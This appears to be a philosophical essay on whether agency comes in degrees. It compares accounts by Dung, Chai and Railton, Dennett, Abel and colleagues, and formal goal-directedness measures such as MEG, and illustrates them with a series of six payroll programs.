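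We can't trust programs' reports of experience in the same way, but we can check whether programs change course for reasons. Suppose an employee emails to say she has closed her account and would like a cheque. Program 4 will still retry the closed account, while Program 6 can read the email and cancel the retry. Rigato uses similar evidence of flexibility to extend the concept of spontaneous action to other animals.

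### Dung's five dimensions

Dung's account is the most fully worked out. He gives each system a profile on five dimensions, two of which (efficacy and planning) he takes from Chan and colleagues.

| Dimension | Minimal level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | There are states the system aims for in many situations and maintains against disturbance | It represents how good outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and chooses by comparing the two |
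| Autonomy | It starts its own behaviour | It also relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge, and can develop goals its designer didn't give it |
| Efficacy | It controls a physical or virtual environment while a human supervises and assists | It acts on the physical world without human help or monitoring |
| Planning | It has learned that some outcomes are worth reaching because of what they make possible | It makes coherent plans over long periods |
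| Intentionality | It has beliefs that it can combine with one another and with its goals, and that it revises on new evidence | It can also reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them |

A pocket calculator has no goal-directedness, because it does not keep seeking any particular state. A chess program has some, since an opponent can usefully think of it as trying to capture her queen. ChatGPT, as Dung describes it, lacks even minimal autonomy because it waits for a prompt. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, scores high on every capacity except efficacy. Dung accepts that her agency is diminished, though she is still an agent.

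The entry for minimal intentionality is a guess at what Dung would accept. He says that having beliefs isn't enough for acting on reasons and reflection is the highest level of this dimension, so it is unclear what the lower level consists of.

### Why many pairs have no ranking

Dung allows flat comparisons such as "A has more agency than B", but only under a strict rule. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two systems' scores on dimension i, then A has more agency than B when

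aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for all five dimensions, and aᵢ > bᵢ for at least one.

Here are rough scores for three systems, with 0 for none, 1 for minimal and 2 for high. The game program learned through reinforcement learning and searches ahead before it moves.

| System | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Game program | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
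| Cat | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The cat has more agency than the bacterium or the game program. The game program is more goal-directed and better at planning than the bacterium but has less efficacy, so neither has more agency than the other, and they aren't equal either.

One could force a ranking by adding up the scores, which gives the game program 5 and the bacterium 4. But if efficacy counts three times as much as each other dimension, the bacterium ranks higher, by 8 to 7. Dung's account gives no basis for choosing the weights, and his rule avoids the need to choose by ranking only pairs whose order is the same under every set of positive weights.

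Measuring agency on several dimensions can make systems hard to rank, because each may be ahead on some of them. If two systems differed on all five dimensions and a coin toss decided which was ahead on each, one system would lead on all five only once in 16 times. With eight dimensions, this would happen only once in 128 times. Real abilities tend to improve together, so one real system should lead another on every dimension more often than this, and that is true of the few systems Wissuchek and Zschech scored.

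They rated four products, as they stood in February 2025, on eight dimensions. Under Dung's rule, four of the six possible pairs can be ranked. The other two pairs both include Copilot Agents, Microsoft's tool for automating repeated tasks. Operator, an OpenAI system that uses websites, scored higher than Copilot Agents on perception, reasoning and self-improvement, but Copilot Agents kept a memory between sessions and Operator didn't. OpenAI's Deep Research scored higher than Copilot Agents on reasoning and lower on three other dimensions.

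### Dung's floor and the payroll programs

Dung also sets a minimum for agency, above which it comes in degrees. A robot that picked its movements at random could start moving by itself and knock things over, but he thinks its independence would serve no purpose. He therefore holds that a system without minimal goal-directedness scores zero on the other four dimensions as well and is not an agent.

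The table applies it to the payroll series. A score in brackets is what a program would get if Dung didn't require it to have a goal first.

| Program and added feature | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: single run | 0 | 0 | 0 (1) | 0 | 0 |
| 2: persistent state | 0 | 0 | 0 (1) | 0 | 0 |
| 3: self-scheduling | 0 | 0 (1) | 0 (1) | 0 | 0 |
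| 4: outcome feedback | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5: adaptation | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6: language model, tools and standing goal | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 |

The ledger doesn't change any of the scores. Program 3 schedules itself, which would raise its autonomy score if it had a goal, but it has none, so it scores zero like the first two. Program 4 retries bounced payments, so it has a state that it restores after a disturbance. This single added feature raises three scores at once, so even this graded account produces a fairly large jump.

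The location of the jump depends on how we read "many situations". Program 4 can handle only one kind of disturbance, a bounced payment, and someone could fairly say that one is too few. In that case, no program before Program 6 would be an agent, and all five scores would rise together at Program 6.

Adaptation moves Program 5 partway to high autonomy, because the program relies on a delay it has learned but never forms a new goal. It still scores 0 on planning, where Dung follows Butlin, but the revised version that learns from total waits would score 1. Most of the remaining increases come from the language model in Program 6, if that model does compare outcomes and plan.

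Efficacy stays at 1 because the programs act through computers and Dung reserves the high level for action in the physical world. That seems wrong for payroll, because sending a month's wages to the wrong account matters more than any damage a robot vacuum cleaner is likely to do to furniture.

By Dung's rule, none of the six programs has less agency than the one before it. This results from how the programmers built the series. If they removed Program 6's timer so that it ran only when the clerk called it, it would lose its autonomy score, much as ChatGPT does. It would still plan better than Program 4, but Program 4 starts by itself, so neither would be more of an agent than the other.

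### Whether the choice of dimensions is arbitrary

Dung divides agency into five dimensions, Chan and colleagues into four, and Wissuchek and Zschech into eight: knowledge, perception, reasoning, interactivity, operation, contextualization, self-improvement and normative alignment. Each of the eight runs from level 0, "non-agentic", to level 3, which is speculative and roughly human-like. Program 2's ledger does count toward agency on this scale, because it raises contextualization from level 0 ("stateless") to level 2 ("memory-based").

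Normative alignment, or how well a system understands and follows social and ethical norms, is the hardest of the eight dimensions to defend, because a burglar is no less an agent than the police officer who arrests him. Wissuchek and Zschech added it after they had Deep Research apply a draft of the scale to 43 AI systems and suggest improvements.

They also group the eight dimensions into "cognitive" and "environmental" agency, add up the levels in each group, and count a total of 6 or more out of 12 as high. Operator scores 8 and 6, which makes it a "complex agent". Copilot Agents scores 5 and 6, which makes it a "task agent". With a cut-off of 7, Operator would become a "research agent" and Copilot Agents a "simple agent". The labels therefore depend on a cut-off that nobody has justified, and on the assumption that a step up in perception counts as much as a step up in reasoning.

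Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, choose only three dimensions of agency. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding across tasks. Independent operation is how far it can proceed without asking a human. Goal persistence is how far it will pursue a goal after its first attempts fail. They leave out measures of intelligence because they want regulators to be able to limit a system's agency without making it less capable.

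Their proposal for doing this relies on the numbers inside a language model that represent the text it is working on. A linear probe is a simple formula that reads one feature off those numbers. Earlier researchers had trained probes to read what a model assumed about its user's age or education, and then changed the assumption by shifting the numbers. Boddy and Joseph would do the same for each of their dimensions:

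h → h + αv

Here h is the list of numbers at some layer of the model, v is the direction that corresponds to, say, goal persistence, and α is the size of the shift. Someone would set a slider between −1 and 1, and a controller would adjust α until a second probe's reading matched the slider. Regulators could then test agents, set limits for particular industries or impose an overall ceiling, and insurers could charge more for agents with higher settings.

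Boddy and Joseph haven't tested this and say it needs validation. Even if the probes work, they would miss part of what makes Program 6 independent. Switching off its timer would stop it from starting by itself but change nothing inside the language model.

Dung argues that his list is useful because each dimension comes from an existing theory of agency, researchers can investigate each one, and the profile may help with questions about risk and moral status. But usefulness depends on the purpose. An insurer might reasonably prefer Boddy and Joseph's list, and a biologist studying bacteria would get little from Dung's dimensions of planning and intentionality.

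His ranking rule does limit the disagreement that different lists of dimensions can cause. If A has more agency than B on five dimensions, adding a sixth can leave the two unranked but can never put B ahead. Removing a dimension can't put B ahead either, though it might make the two equal. People with overlapping lists can therefore disagree a great deal about which pairs can be ranked without ranking any pair in opposite orders.

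This protection fails when people disagree about which direction counts as more agency. Boddy and Joseph see it as a sign of more agency when a system keeps deciding in the same way regardless of what the task requires. Chai and Railton value flexibility and think that an agent with more built-in responses is worse at adapting to change. Program 4's fixed two-day wait would therefore raise its score on Boddy and Joseph's list and lower it on Chai and Railton's.

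### Degrees of what?

If the dimensions are separate, calling them all "agency" may be just a habit. We could also score people on height, wealth and chess skill, but someone who scored higher on all three wouldn't have more of some overall quality.

Chai and Railton list seven capacities involved in agency, each on a potentially continuous scale: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. They call the set a "functional kind", meaning that the capacities together let a system pursue a goal over time and in varied circumstances. Several of the capacities are built from others. Expectation combines representation with goals to give each possible action an expected value, decision-making selects an action by that value, and learning corrects the expectation when the result differs from it.

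On Chai and Railton's account, the ability to use information and internal resources to get something done comes in degrees. The capacities involved work together, unlike height, wealth and chess skill. Dung could say something similar, because he treats his four other dimensions as ways of pursuing goals. But he also holds that those four are conceptually independent, so a system could be high on any one of them and low on the rest.

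The more the capacities depend on each other, the stronger the reply to the objection, but the weaker the case for a purely graded view. A weather model represents things but has no goals, and it doesn't seem to have even a small amount of agency. Chai and Railton note that image classifiers don't usually count as agents, since they only predict and categorize. If a system can't pursue anything until the capacities work together, then agency requires a minimum set of them, and a system with only part of that set has no agency.

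*Agents Without Agency*, by Timaite and Castelle, disputes the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual. A program's efficacy, for example, depends partly on the permissions that other people give it, so any score for efficacy has to include them. If the company cancels Program 6's access to the bank, the program can no longer pay anyone, although its code, memory and language model are unchanged.

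### Whether everything gets a little agency

A third objection is that if agency comes in degrees, there is no natural point below which things have none. If Program 6 has a lot of agency and Program 4 has some, then a calculator may have a little, and a falling stone may have slightly less.

Agency can come in degrees even if some things have none, because a scale can have a zero. For Dung, a system without any goal has no agency. Wissuchek and Zschech include a non-agentic level on every dimension, and Chai and Railton say that a grain of sand in a current is fundamentally different from a sponge larva, even if the two move in similar ways. It is harder for Chan and colleagues to rule out that everything has some agency, because they don't say what would give a system none.

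Still, the zero point on a scale is a threshold, so something should change there. Chai and Railton are vague about this, since they credit even a single nerve cell with a "most basic form of agency". Dung can be more specific, because on his account a system has goals when assuming that it has them helps us predict, understand or control it. Other researchers have tried to quantify this idea.

The assumption doesn't help predict what Program 3 will do if you already know the payday schedule. It helps a little with Program 4, because a bank employee who knows only that the program is trying to get everyone paid can predict that it will retry a bounced payment. The programmer who wrote the retry rule could have predicted that without the assumption.

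## Whether agency depends on how an observer describes the system

If having a goal only meant that someone finds it useful to assume one, Program 4 would have a goal for the bank employee but not for the programmer, although both are dealing with the same code. Some philosophers and computer scientists hold a view close to this. They think that whether a program is an agent depends partly on choices an observer makes, so a complete description of the program's parts would not settle the question. They disagree about whether an observer who has made those choices can still be wrong about whether the program is an agent.

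### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asks how someone playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. She could take the physical stance and trace the electricity through its circuits, which is hopeless in practice. She could take the design stance and follow the program's instructions, assuming the machine works as designed. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict this way. Her best hope is the intentional stance. She assumes that the computer has certain information and goals, then works out the most rational move given these and expects the computer to make it.

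Dennett wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it. The same person can take the intentional stance towards a chess computer when playing against it and the physical stance when repairing it. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett rejected the conclusion that agency therefore depends only on the observer. He used the example of the lectern in his lecture room. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. But one has to know what the lectern will do before choosing its beliefs and desires, so the description predicts nothing new. The intentional stance helps a little in predicting a thermostat and a great deal in predicting a chess computer.

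We are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but Dennett thinks the facts about how well it would work are "perfectly objective". Robert Nozick imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict people's movements from the particles in their bodies, so how much the stance helps might seem to depend on who uses it. Dennett replies with the example of a stockbroker, who can order 500 shares with many different finger movements and words and have about the same effect on the market. He argues that Martians who calculated each movement without seeing what the alternatives had in common would miss a real regularity.

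By this reasoning, Program 4's programmer and the bank employee can both use the same pattern in the program's behaviour, although only the employee needs it. The pattern is limited because Program 4 can only retry a payment or send an email. Program 6 might ask for new bank details, arrange a cheque or write to a manager, so someone who knows its goal can often predict the result without knowing which steps the program will take.

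### When a pattern is real

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a test for whether such a regularity is real. A picture made of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits to describe dot by dot. If the dots form regular bars, one can instead describe the bars and list the exceptions. A pattern is real if some description of this kind is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has thought of that description.

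Suppose someone flips each dot with probability p. By a standard result in information theory, the exceptions then take about 900 × H(p) bits to describe, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| Chance of flipping each dot | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

Describing the bars takes only a few more bits. The pattern fades gradually and disappears at 50%, so a pattern can be objective and come in degrees but still have a zero point.

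The same data can also contain two patterns. Suppose one accountant thinks Program 6 is trying to pay everyone correctly and another thinks it is trying to avoid complaints. They nearly always expect the same behaviour, but they disagree when the program has underpaid someone who hasn't noticed. If it corrects some of these mistakes and ignores others, and neither accountant can find out why, each will be right about some cases and treat the rest as noise. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which goal is the real one. An interpretation can still be plainly wrong, such as when its defender has to invent a new far-fetched story each time it fails.

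Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far this account commits Dennett to saying that beliefs are real, and proposes a stricter test. If a system clearly has a pattern, a short computer program should be able to translate the system's physical states into that pattern. One could match the states of a rock to the moves of a chess game, but the program would have to list the moves one by one, so the chess game would be in the program rather than in the rock.

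### Four choices behind a verdict

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame. The paper uses a definition of agency with four conditions, taken largely from Barandiaran and colleagues, and argues that each condition depends on a choice. These four choices make up the frame.

An observer must first choose a boundary between the system and its surroundings. Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of her surroundings, depending on how she uses it. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) describes the same problem in programs that learn Atari games. Engineers often shrink the screen image before the program learns from it. They can count the shrinking as part of the game or as part of the player, and the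 program learns the same thing either way.

Jiang shows with a small example that the choice of boundary can still change what theorists conclude. Two situations are equally common, and the only available action earns 1 in one and 0 in the other. The system can't tell them apart, so it expects 0.5 in both. This estimate is wrong in both situations if the boundary places them in the environment as distinct situations, but exactly right if the environment is described as a single situation with a random reward. A standard formula gives a lower bound on average reward of −0.5 under the first description and 0.5 under the second, although the system earns an average of 0.5 under both.

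The observer must also choose what counts as the source of an action. A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its own movement, while a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not. Abel and colleagues, drawing on a causal definition of agents by Kenton and colleagues, argue that whether a system counts as the source depends on which variables a causal model contains. Program 3 starts its own run if the model begins with its entry in the scheduler, but if the model also includes the programmers' decision to write that instruction, the program passes on a cause that began with them.

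In *Agency in Physics*, Rovelli (2020) reaches a similar conclusion. Compressing a gas heats it, whether a person pushes a piston or the wind pushes air down a mountain. Someone studying the gas counts both the person and the wind as agents because she doesn't trace the causes any further back. Rovelli calls a system an "independent agent" if its internal workings are too complex for us to reconstruct. Program 6 would probably qualify today, but it would stop qualifying if researchers came to understand its language model well enough. Dennett wanted to avoid this kind of result. He suggested it would be intolerable for something to be a believer for one observer but not for a cleverer one.

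An observer also needs some principle, such as preferring simple explanations, to decide which goals are meaningful, because any behaviour fits some goal. Abel and colleagues describe a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. One can say that its goal is to set the temperature to 20 degrees, just as one can say that a rock's goal is to roll downhill. They also cite a result about inferring rewards from behaviour. If every outcome is worth zero, no action is worse than any other, so whatever a system does fits that reward.

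Finally, the observer must decide what counts as adaptation. Program 1 pays someone more when she works more hours. It adapts if any change in output caused by a change in input counts as adaptation, but not if the rule it uses to calculate pay has to change.

Abel and colleagues say that their argument is purely philosophical. They do not precisely define a reference frame or prove that agency depends on one.

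### What mathematicians have proved

The claim about goals already had mathematical support. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) represent a system by how it would respond to every possible series of inputs, then ask which combinations of a goal and beliefs about the world would make those responses the best possible.

They prove that every system has at least one such combination. If the system is deterministic, at least one combination makes its actual behaviour the only best choice. An observer can always say the system believes that if it ever does anything else, it can no longer succeed. On this reading, Program 1 pays each wage because it believes that any other payment would make success impossible. So an observer can't identify agents just by checking whether a system's behaviour is ideal for some goal.

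McGregor and colleagues suspect that a belief like Program 1's would rarely, if ever, help to explain a real system, but their mathematics doesn't yet provide a way to rank one reading above another. They think limits on what a system can compute or remember may provide one.

Another approach also looks inside the system. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) checks whether a system's internal states can stand for beliefs about hidden facts, and whether its actions are optimal given those beliefs and a goal, but someone still has to propose the goal. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) treats the goal as imposed by the observer. If the observer designed the system, the goal may be part of its specification, while a biologist may base the choice of goal on a guess about how an organism evolved.

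*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), which most of Abel's team also worked on, suggests a simpler test. Roughly, a system's plasticity is how much its inputs can affect its outputs, and its empowerment is how much its outputs can affect its later inputs. The paper speculates that a system is best thought of as an agent if and only if it has some of both. It also proves that a system's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the system's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. Both quantities are precisely defined, but to calculate them, one must first decide where the system ends and its environment begins.

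### Moving the boundary of Program 2

Program 2 shows how much depends on that decision. The table compares three boundaries, ignoring accidental effects such as an underpaid employee resigning.

| What the system includes | Does it keep information between runs? | Does it start its own runs? | Can its output affect its later input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code | No | No | Yes, through the ledger |
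| The code and the ledger | Yes | No | No |
| The code, the ledger and the clerk | Yes | Yes | Yes, through replies to the clerk |

If the ledger is treated as outside the system, Program 2 has both plasticity and empowerment, so it would count as an agent. If the ledger is treated as inside, Program 2 has no empowerment and would not count as an agent. If the clerk is included as well, the system meets all three conditions in the table, but mainly because it now contains a person.

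Redrawing the boundary doesn't change the program, and some facts about it are the same for every boundary. It pays the same wages on the same day, and if someone deletes the ledger, its year-to-date figures will be wrong. The company can predict both without deciding whether the ledger is part of the program's memory or its environment.

### Relative does not have to mean arbitrary

Velocity is also relative to a reference frame. A seated passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Both descriptions are correct, and anyone who knows the train's speed can work out one from the other. Observers using either frame also agree about when the train hits a barrier.

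The choice of boundary is much like this. When we move the ledger inside Program 2, what we called feedback becomes memory, and we can translate one description into the other. The boundary also partly determines which system we are talking about. A woman weighs more with her stick than without it, but both weights are matters of fact. Abel and colleagues recognise that the boundary may differ from their other conditions in this way, and say that their argument doesn't depend on it alone.

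The disagreement about adaptation looks more like one about a word. Two people can agree about everything Program 1 does and still disagree about whether to call it adaptive, just as they can agree about a person's height and disagree about whether that person is tall. Their disagreement doesn't make the person's height depend on the observer. Some difficulty remains, because an observer may still have to decide what belongs to a program's rule and what belongs to its state.

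Goals are the least like velocity. A system's goal can be described in several ways, but the choice between them isn't arbitrary, because some descriptions predict the system's behavior better than others. If a thermostat's goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees, it should turn the heating up when someone opens a window on a cold day. A working thermostat does this, but one that is stuck on a single output doesn't. We can still say that the stuck thermostat's goal is to send the signal it always sends, but, as with Dennett's lectern, this description doesn't help us predict anything we didn't already know.

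Abel and colleagues suggest that observers might choose frames by their power to predict or explain, and leave this for further research. Choosing frames this way would restore an objective answer in many cases, but not all. People may differ over whether they prefer a simple description with many errors or a complicated one with few. There may also be ties, like the one between the two accountants.

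Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison understates how much rival interpretations can differ. People using different scales would still make the same prediction about whether water will freeze, but the accountants would make different predictions about what Program 6 will do about an underpayment. In such cases, agency depends on the observer more deeply than velocity does.

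Good predictions in the past also may not carry over to new circumstances. A comment on the forum post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* objects that if agency just means being predictable from the stance, it can't explain why the predictions come true. Suppose the company moves Program 6 to a country with unfamiliar banks. The stance's past success alone gives little reason to expect it to work there. Dennett separates how the stance works from why it works. He says it works partly because designers or evolution made the system fit for its purpose, and the rest of the explanation depends on the machinery inside. Explaining why the stance works for Program 6 therefore means studying the language model and how its makers trained it.

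### Two replies in defence of objective agency

Kagan and colleagues object that if agency depended on a frame, it would be a property of a perspective and not of the system, so it couldn't be objective. But a relation can be objective too. A train's speed relative to the track is a fact, even though the train has no speed in isolation. The objection is stronger against the claim that observers choose their frames arbitrarily. Kagan and colleagues also face the problem of where to draw a system's boundary, since they admit that the line between a system and its environment can be fuzzy, especially when one system operates inside another.

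*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises the same regress as Barandiaran and colleagues, in which every observer who draws a boundary needs another observer. Abel and colleagues could answer that a frame doesn't need an observer. The train has a speed relative to the track even when nobody measures it, and Program 2's code has an input and an output whether or not anyone treats it separately from the ledger.

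Dung accepts Dennett's account of minimal goals but denies that these goals exist only relative to an interpreter. He holds that they consist in objective patterns of behaviour, which someone can discern by taking the intentional stance. A table has no goals because it doesn't move and so has no such pattern.

This answers the broken thermostat case well, because the goal we assign to the thermostat adds nothing to what we already know. It helps less with the two accountants, because both of their patterns may be objective. Dung's position is therefore compatible with a modest version of frame-dependence, in which the patterns in the behaviour don't depend on the observer, but observers with different purposes may pick out different ones.

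### Having agency and being called an agent

When people regard machines as agents is a separate question. Anicker and colleagues, whose work Timaite and Castelle discuss, study how people tell agents from non-agents and when they begin to treat AI systems as agents. In one experiment, a chatbot seemed agent-like to some participants but not to others. Researchers can learn this from a questionnaire, but not whether the chatbot keeps pursuing a goal when something gets in its way.

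According to Abel and colleagues, if two observers adopt the same frame and still disagree about whether a program is an agent, at least one of them is wrong. Dennett makes a similar point when he compares the intentional stance to astrology. Many people believe in astrological patterns, but nobody has got rich by betting on them. If a company began advertising Program 1 as an agent, more people might call it one, but its behaviour would be no easier to predict.

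Timaite and Castelle think agency arises in social interactions, where people decide whom or what to hold accountable, and is not a separate property to discover. They also think that talk of AI agents can help companies shift blame onto their products. One can share that worry without accepting their view of agency. For example, a company that blames Program 6 for a missed payday may be describing the program's behaviour correctly and still owe its staff their wages.

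### Thresholds and degrees within a frame

If judgments about agency always depend on a frame, the question "Is agency graded?" is incomplete until the frame is specified. Abel and colleagues treat agency as something a system either has or lacks within a given frame, though they leave room for a version with degrees. The threshold can move when the frame changes. For example, the first program to adapt is either Program 1 or Program 5, depending on what counts as adaptation.

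One way to compare programs across these shifting thresholds is to adapt Dung's ranking rule: Program 6 has at least as strong a claim to agency as Program 4 if it passes in every reasonable frame in which Program 4 does. This is safer than building a scale from the number of frames in which each program passes. Program 6 would probably pass in more frames than Program 4, but there is no obvious way to count them, since someone could split one definition of adaptation into ten slightly different ones.

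Dennett argues for degrees in another way. He imagines engineers improving a thermostat by giving it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel. With these additions, its internal states become more closely tied to rooms and heating, until it would be hard to use the device for anything else. He finds no "magic moment" at which it begins to represent the world. But the simplest thermostat still differs from the lectern, because the intentional stance adds a little in its case and nothing in the lectern's. This looks like a scale that starts at zero, although Dennett thinks any attempt to separate real believers from things we merely treat as believers would either go on forever or stop at an arbitrary decision.

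Comparing programs requires describing them in the same way. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agents relative to several choices, including what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look, and compares systems only when those choices match. Program 2 and Program 6 both keep a file on a disk and read it the next time they run. Someone who treats Program 2's ledger as outside the system but Program 6's memory file as inside it might conclude that only Program 6 has a memory.

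## Whether formal measures of goal-directedness rise smoothly or jump

If programs become agents at a definite point, a good measure of agency might jump there, as the volume of water does when it freezes. Researchers haven't agreed on a measure of agency, but several have proposed measures of goal-directedness, the tendency to bring about some state of the world across varied conditions. On most accounts of agency, an agent needs at least this tendency.

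### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. An observer watches what a system does and compares two explanations. One is that the system is a device, which follows a table listing a response to each input. The other is that it is an agent, which has a goal and usually picks the best action for reaching it. The observer starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

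P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Each probability on the right is an average over many possible goals or tables. An explanation therefore gets little support if hardly any of those goals or tables would have produced the behaviour.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible device used a table to choose the triangle's next move based on its last move and the kind of square in front of it. There are about 280 trillion such tables. Each possible agent tried to reach one of the balloons.

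| What the triangle did | Probability that it was an agent |
|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Less than one in 100 million |
| Went straight to a balloon | 0.999 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 0.99999 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. An observer who allows for agents that change their goals would conclude that the triangle was almost certainly an agent, while an observer who doesn't would conclude that it was almost certainly a device. Orseau and colleagues accept that the verdict depends on which explanations the observer considers, and they call their definition relative.

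These probabilities measure an observer's confidence that a program is an agent, so the fact that most are close to 0 or 1 doesn't show that agency is all or nothing. Suppose each step a program takes is 1.2 times as likely if it is an agent as if it is a device. Starting from even odds, the probability that it is an agent rises to 0.86 after 10 steps and 0.9999 after 50, although the program hasn't changed.

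Watching a program for longer doesn't help when the two explanations are equally good. Orseau and colleagues place a thermostat on the "knife edge" because "if it's cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Program 4 is similar, since "wait two days and try again" is about as simple as "get everyone paid". A slightly more complicated retry rule might make agency the more likely explanation, but it's hard to see why anything else would change at that point.

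### Whether the system would respond to different consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that a method that looks only at what a system does can mistake an accident for a goal, as when a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The paper proposes that agents are systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would not grow if someone widened the pipe.

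Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. Suppose experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse time to learn this. If the mouse starts going left, how it chooses seems to depend on what its choices lead to. To make sure, the experimenters also check that the mouse stops responding to the cheese's position when its moves no longer affect where it ends up.

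A similar check separates goals from means. The mouse would stop adjusting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that such experiments correctly identify which variables are decisions and which are goals, under assumptions that include agents always choosing the best option available.

A thermostat fails this test because if someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it will keep switching the cooler on in cold weather. Program 4 fails too. If a bank starts freezing accounts after two-day retries, the program will keep retrying after two days. Program 5 passes because its delay changes when the bank's behaviour does, although Butlin's stricter account would probably exclude it.

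These verdicts change if the system includes its makers. The programmers would have written Program 1 differently if the bank had worked differently, so Program 1 and its programmers together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a thermostat and its makers, and they think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. They also count the process of training a system with reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the frozen system it produces. Butlin says the frozen system can be an agent too.

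The test gives a yes-or-no answer, but that answer depends on whether a graded quantity is above zero. Any change in how the system chooses is enough, so a version of Program 5 that adjusted its delay by only a minute a year would pass. In a post on the Alignment Forum, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues write that adaptation varies in how fast it happens, how well it restores performance, how many kinds of change the system can handle and how many different goals it can take on. They conclude that agency comes in degrees, although three of them had also worked on *Discovering Agents*.

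### Scoring how well a goal predicts choices

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) found in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the method in *Discovering Agents* can give different results depending on how someone draws the causal diagram. The method finds an agent if the diagram includes separate variables for the rules that govern a mouse and its surroundings, but finds none if the diagram leaves them out. They instead propose a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random.

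To calculate it, the observer first writes the goal as a utility function U, which gives every outcome a value. For each level of success that a system could achieve, the observer then finds the most random way of choosing that achieves it on average. Using the most random one avoids assuming anything about the system except how well it does. The observer then takes whichever of these models best predicts the system's actual choices and subtracts the accuracy of a random guess:

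MEG(π) = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(D) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual way of choosing, and m is one of the models. The sum covers every decision D, m(D) is the probability the model gave to the choice the system made, n is the number of options, and E is the average over the system's behaviour.

Suppose a program has to choose between two retry delays and picks the better one with probability p. The model that predicts it best also gives the better delay a probability of p. With logarithms to base 2, the score in bits is

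1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Probability of the better delay | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.0003 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 1 |

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* gives the example of a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The mouse scores 0.19 in the paper, which uses natural logarithms. This is equivalent to the 0.28 bits given by the formula above.

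The score is zero for a program that chooses at random or can't affect the outcome, and it rises from there without a jump. It doesn't distinguish success from reliable failure, so a program that picks the better delay only 25% of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving worse-than-random choices a negative score could fix this.

The score also depends heavily on the test conditions. If two days is the best delay at the only bank in the test, Program 4 scores 1 bit, while Program 5 scores less while it is still trying other delays. Now suppose that two days is best at half the banks and five days at the other half, and that every right choice is worth the same. Program 4 is right half the time and scores 0, while a version of Program 5 that has learned the best delay for each bank scores 1. MacDermott and colleagues accept that the score can change with the conditions,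 and suggest that deliberately changing them, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate real goals from accidental ones.

They tested the score on a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where a system had to reach a corner without going over a cliff while wind sometimes blew it towards the edge. The score fell as they made the system choose random moves more often, from 2.4 with 10% random moves to 0.95 with 30%, 0.20 with 50% and 0.003 with 70%. These scores can be greater than 1 because they are totals over many moves, measured in natural-logarithm units. Scores were higher when an algorithm searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, at 26.1 with 10% random moves and 2.9 with 50%.

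In a second experiment, the system always made the best move, but the goal grew from one square to four. The score fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising slightly to 18.9. An easier goal generally gives a lower score because more kinds of behaviour would reach it, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it. Comparing the two experiments also suggests that a little randomness can lower the score sharply, from 37.8 with no random moves to 2.4 with 10%.

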